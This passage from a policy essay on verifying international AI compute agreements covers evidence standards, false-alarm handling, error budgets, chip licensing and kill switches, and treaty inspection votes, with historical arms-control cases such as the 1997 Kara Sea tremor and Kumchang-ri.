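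The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would set a slower timetable. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible tip and update the whistleblower every 30 days, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. This is reasonable for tracing smuggled chips, but a secret training programme with 100,000 H100s could finish two runs of 10^26 FLOP each before that deadline.

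Before asking the operator to explain an alert, the verifier should collect its own camera recordings and meter readings and require the operator to preserve its logs, because asking for an explanation warns a cheater.

The standard of proof should rise with the harm a mistake would do. US export law already works roughly like this. To put a company on the Entity List, which forces suppliers to get a licence before selling to it, officials need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens US interests. To impose a civil penalty, BIS has to show that a violation is more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

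MIRI's draft treaty specifies much less carefully how strong the evidence must be. It allows a challenge inspection on "credible information", and sabotage or military strikes on "credible evidence". It requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but these conditions limit the response and don't set how sure anyone has to be. The draft sets no standard of evidence for its council to find that a state broke the treaty.

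### What each step does to the odds

Suppose a verifier begins with 1,000 alerts, of which ten are real. The rates in this example are invented. The recheck clears 95% of the false alerts and wrongly clears 5% of the real ones. The explanation then clears 80% of the remaining false alerts, wider disclosure clears 70% of those still left, and the site visit clears 90% of the rest. Each of these three steps also wrongly clears 10% of the remaining real alerts.

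| Cases still open after | False | Real | Chance that a case is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Technical recheck | 50 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Private explanation | 10 | 8.6 | 46% |
| Wider disclosure | 3 | 7.7 | 72% |
| Site visit | 0.3 | 6.9 | 96% |

About 11 cases lead to a site visit, which would fit within the 20 a year that MIRI's draft allows for each country. But the procedure wrongly clears three of the ten real violations. Adding more steps would further protect honest operators but miss more violations.

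As with sensors, the benefit shrinks if the steps tend to make the same mistakes. A cheater with a well-prepared cover story might pass both the explanation and the wider disclosure, and an honest operator with disorganized records might fail both.

### Secrets and appeals

Each step shows the verifier more, and details that look harmless separately can be sensitive when combined. Daley points out that a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of out-of-service chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An adversary can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that the operator can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

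A dishonest verifier could repeatedly declare alerts unexplained in order to see more logs. A yearly limit on wider disclosures would reduce that incentive, as would making the verifier pay for disclosures that reveal no problem.

Appeals need people who had no part in the original decision. The article on disputes in MIRI's draft treaty provides no appeal from the council's finding that a state broke the treaty. The council would review a military strike or an act of sabotage afterwards, too late to prevent damage to a data centre.

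### An error budget

Some failures will remain unexplained even if everyone is honest. An error budget is how many such failures both sides agree in advance to tolerate.

With a million checks a day and a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate, an honest operator has about 365 false alarms a year. Suppose rechecks and explanations account for 355 of them, leaving an average of ten unexplained. If false alarms are independent, an honest operator will have 19 or more unexplained alarms in only 0.7% of years, so the parties could set the budget at 18 a year.

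Exceeding the budget would send all of the year's unexplained cases to the expert panel together, which might reveal a pattern that no one could see in a single case. The excess would not count as a breach.

An operator that wants to cheat can also use the budget to estimate how many violations it could hide. If it disguised ten violations a year as faults, it would average 20 unexplained failures and have a 62% chance of exceeding the limit. With only two, the chance would be about 4%.

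The limit should therefore cover the size of the failures as well as their number. If each of the 18 concealed an hour's work by a site with 100,000 H100s, together they could hide about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, more than twice what MIRI's draft allows for a whole training run. Eighteen lost translations would hide almost no computation, and a budget in FLOP would reflect this difference. Separate budgets for each site and type of fault would also help, because a dozen missing records of one kind at one site deserve more attention than a dozen scattered faults.

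Nobody can set these numbers without first measuring how often honest systems fail. Daley suggests tests with threats agreed beforehand, disclosed funding, independent replication and stated margins of error. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the nuclear test ban's monitoring system before the treaty existed. Daley considers that far too long for AI and proposes short cycles of testing, starting with unofficial exercises. Without shared measurements, opponents of a deal could demand an error budget of zero, knowing that no real equipment could meet it.

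### After a false alarm

Suppose a damaged cable delays replies from Johor, and badly written software records 5,000 chips as having moved. When an engineer finds the cable fault a week later, the verifier has several things to put right.

It should first clear the operator in writing and send the clearance to everyone who heard the accusation. It should lift any restrictions, pay the operator's reasonable costs, and destroy the logs it obtained, except those it needs to document the mistake. Next, it should add the cause and the evidence that confirmed it to its list of known faults.

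Then it has to correct the rule, so that the software records a late reply as "not confirmed". Engineers should run the corrected rule on old cases, because customers who received penalties under the old one may also be innocent. They should also run it on known violations, because a change that stops false alarms can make a detector miss real violations, as happened in Kimpson's single-chip experiment.

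From 1999, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software reported shortfalls at branches that had lost no money. Prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, brought cases against more than 900 of the people who ran those branches. Courts presumed that the computer was working properly, and defendants could hardly show otherwise because the Post Office did not tell them about faults it knew of. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions. An agency that monitors AI compute should have to disclose its software's known faults to anyone it accuses, and an operator should not have to prove that the agency's equipment is faulty.

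No chip buyer is publicly known to have been wrongly accused because of a location check, which is unsurprising because few buyers have faced such a check. The investigation of Megaspeed is still unresolved.

The closest example may be WuXi Biologics, a Chinese drug manufacturer. In February 2022, BIS put two of its subsidiaries on the Unverified List, which is for buyers that officials have not managed to check. BIS did not accuse them of breaking any rule, but the parent company's shares fell by more than a fifth. BIS completed its checks and removed both subsidiaries within the year. Investors apparently did not distinguish unconfirmed buyers from guilty ones, so the verifier should keep the names of unconfirmed buyers private for as long as it can.

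A committee of officials from several US departments can add a company to the more serious Entity List by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. The law also exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual court review. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, was more successful in 2021 because the Defense Department had put it on a different list, of alleged military companies. The department's evidence included an award that the Chinese government gave Xiaomi's founder. A federal judge found the evidence thin and blocked the decision, and the department dropped Xiaomi from the list two months later.

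### Who has the power to act

A vendor can act fastest because it can stop selling without having to meet a particular standard of proof or give the customer a hearing. A customer that loses its supply of the latest Nvidia chips may have no good alternative. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has disclosed no procedure for enforcing its new tracking requirement, so customers cannot tell what would get them cut off or how they could object. The requirement also affects resellers, such as International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

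A company may keep receiving chips after the manufacturer stops selling to it. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 Nvidia processors that November. If both accounts are right, the chips presumably came through another seller or had left Nvidia before the cut-off.

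BIS has wider powers. US law gives its parent agency, the Commerce Department, broad authority to block chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. BIS can refuse a licence, or suspend a company's export rights for 180 days without a hearing if it thinks a violation is imminent. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. In 2023, the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei.

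BIS also has a policy for cases where it cannot find out what happened. If a foreign government prevents a check on a buyer for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List. The deadlines stop governments from stalling forever, but BIS can end up punishing a company for something only its government controls.

Congress can restrict sales without any finding about a particular buyer. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would not depend on reliable sensors, but it would apply to honest and dishonest Chinese buyers alike.

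The European Commission acts against models rather than chips. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. The Commission's powers are the closest existing match to the illustrated procedure.

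Treaty members can vote for an inspection, but they depend on each other to carry out stronger measures. MIRI's council could demand extra monitoring, order a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions, but it would rely on states to enforce these decisions. Existing treaties suggest that the response might be limited. In 2021, after investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended its voting rights.

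### A finding or an automatic shut-off

With all these powers, a person decides before anyone loses anything, whereas an automatic shut-off stops the machine before people investigate.

The Chip Security Act would only locate chips, leaving decisions to people. The version Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a lock that stops chips from working outside an approved area. The December version may differ, although people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the changes were minimal.

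Huizenga's text would still let the department require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted to a forbidden destination. Read literally, this includes chips that are switched off. Companies would first have a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, and the final rule would have to say how long that is. A limit of one day would lead to reports about power cuts, while a limit of six months would give smugglers time to get away. Breaking the Act's rules would count as an export-control violation, so a company could be penalised for missing the deadline to report a failed check, even if the chip had never moved.

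Representative Bill Foster's planned operating licences would go further. Each advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. Reuters described an earlier plan of his to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. He has not published the new text, so it isn't clear how often chips would check their licences or what would happen if a check got no response.

Isolated errors would do little harm. At a site with 10,000 chips, perhaps 200 fail each year anyway, and operators keep spares. If one chip in 10,000 wrongly lost its licence each year, the site would have about one more chip out of service.

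Errors that affected every chip at once would be far worse. In December 2018, a security certificate in Ericsson's network software expired, and about 30 million people in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day. If a similar mistake stopped a million H100s for a day, the lost rent would be about $48 million at $2 an hour per chip, before counting the harm to hospitals or banks that relied on them. An attacker who took control of the licensing system could cause the same outage deliberately. Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that kill switches would be a gift to hackers, according to Freedom Bunker.

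Longer licences would reduce the risk. If a licence lasted 30 days and chips began trying to renew it after 15, a failure at the licensing office could last two weeks without stopping anyone's work. But a smuggler with 10,000 stolen H100s and fresh licences would also have 30 days, long enough for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. No licence length avoids both problems, because a chip cannot distinguish a failure at the office from a smuggler disconnecting it from the network.

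A licence system could still require a finding before a licence is refused. BIS could be required to renew every licence automatically unless a named official had signed a refusal, with reasons and a right of appeal. This would prevent most wrongful shut-offs caused by a faulty alert, but not those caused by a fault in the licensing system itself.

### Voting for an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty both allow members to demand an inspection. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it within 12 hours, whereas a test-ban inspection requires votes in favour from 30 of the 51 council members within four days of the request.

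| Agreement | Council | Rule | What stops an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | Goes ahead unless blocked | 31 votes against |
| Test-ban treaty | 51 | Needs 30 votes in favour | 22 members who don't vote yes |
| MIRI's draft | 15 | Needs a majority in favour | 8 members who don't vote yes |

If 43% of each council abstained to avoid offending the suspected state, that would be enough to stop a test-ban inspection, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. It would not stop a chemical weapons inspection, which only votes against can block. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars the accuser and the accused from voting, while MIRI's draft has no such rule.

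The chemical weapons rule is better at preventing a suspected state's allies from protecting it, but it is easier to abuse because a single state can send inspectors into a rival's factory. The convention limits the damage by letting the inspected state cover sensitive equipment and papers, and its council can consider charging the accuser for an abusive request. The test-ban treaty goes further by allowing its council to suspend an abusive accuser's right to request inspections.

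Neither rule has had a real test, because the test-ban treaty is not in force and no state is known to have demanded a chemical weapons challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments may hold back because they fear revealing their intelligence, prompting a request in return or finding nothing. An AI agency that relied on states to ask for inspections might therefore carry out very few. Under MIRI's draft, the council can also propose an inspection based on its own analysts' work, so that no single government would have to make the accusation.

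### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. Seismometers could not always be used to tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, Daley writes, though the two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording.

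How much that gap mattered depended on the earlier steps. If 70 tremors a year were unexplained and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 4% chance of finding it and seven would have a 10% chance. If better analysis cut the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that both governments might have gained more from better seismology than from a few extra inspections.

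Opponents of a ban exploited the remaining doubt, arguing that a cheater could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which was possible in principle but hard to do. The treaty left out underground tests, and the two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

### A tremor under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American intelligence had recently seen activity at the site, and officials suspected a test. Washington asked Moscow for an explanation, and newspapers reported the suspicion before the end of the month.

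More careful analysis placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. Seismologists also found that a smaller tremor had followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the case, and in November the US government said the event had not been a nuclear explosion.

The activity at the site was an unremarkable coincidence, though it had looked like confirmation from a second source. If the site was busy for a third of the year, about a third of nearby earthquakes would happen during those periods. Rechecking the location would have answered most of the question while the case was still confidential. Instead, Russia spent more than two months under public suspicion, and opponents of the test-ban treaty cited the episode as proof that nobody could verify the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in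 1999, though it had many other reasons.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that North Korea was digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri. US intelligence analysts suspected it would house a reactor or a plant to extract plutonium, either of which would have broken a 1994 agreement. North Korea denied this and at one point demanded $300 million to allow an inspection.

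In March 1999, the two governments agreed on a visit, while the United States was also promising food aid. An American team went in that May and found an unfinished, largely empty set of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant and was badly suited to either. A second visit a year later found nothing new.

The visit worked because it replaced an argument about satellite images with measurements of the tunnels. But it came nine months after the news reports, which was long enough to remove equipment, though hardly long enough to alter the tunnels. With that much notice, an operator could empty an AI data centre and leave a building suited to almost any kind of computing, so the 24-hour access deadline in MIRI's draft matters more for chips than it would have for tunnels.

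Clearing Kumchang-ri did not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant at a different site. A clearance after a false alarm should therefore name the site and the suspicion it covers, and be limited to them.

### Iraq before the war

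The American case against Iraq rested on several signals. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which some analysts thought were for enriching uranium. Documents appeared to show that it had sought uranium from Niger, and an Iraqi defector described mobile laboratories for biological weapons.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that the Niger documents were fakes, that the tubes were probably not for enrichment, and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the defector later admitted that he had made up his story. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

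In terms of the seven steps, governments jumped from unfinished site visits to the most extreme consequence. A higher standard of proof might not have stopped them, because some officials treated each empty warehouse as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. On that reasoning, no inspection could have cleared Iraq. The parties to an AI agreement could guard against this by writing down, before inspectors leave for a suspected site, which results would close the case.
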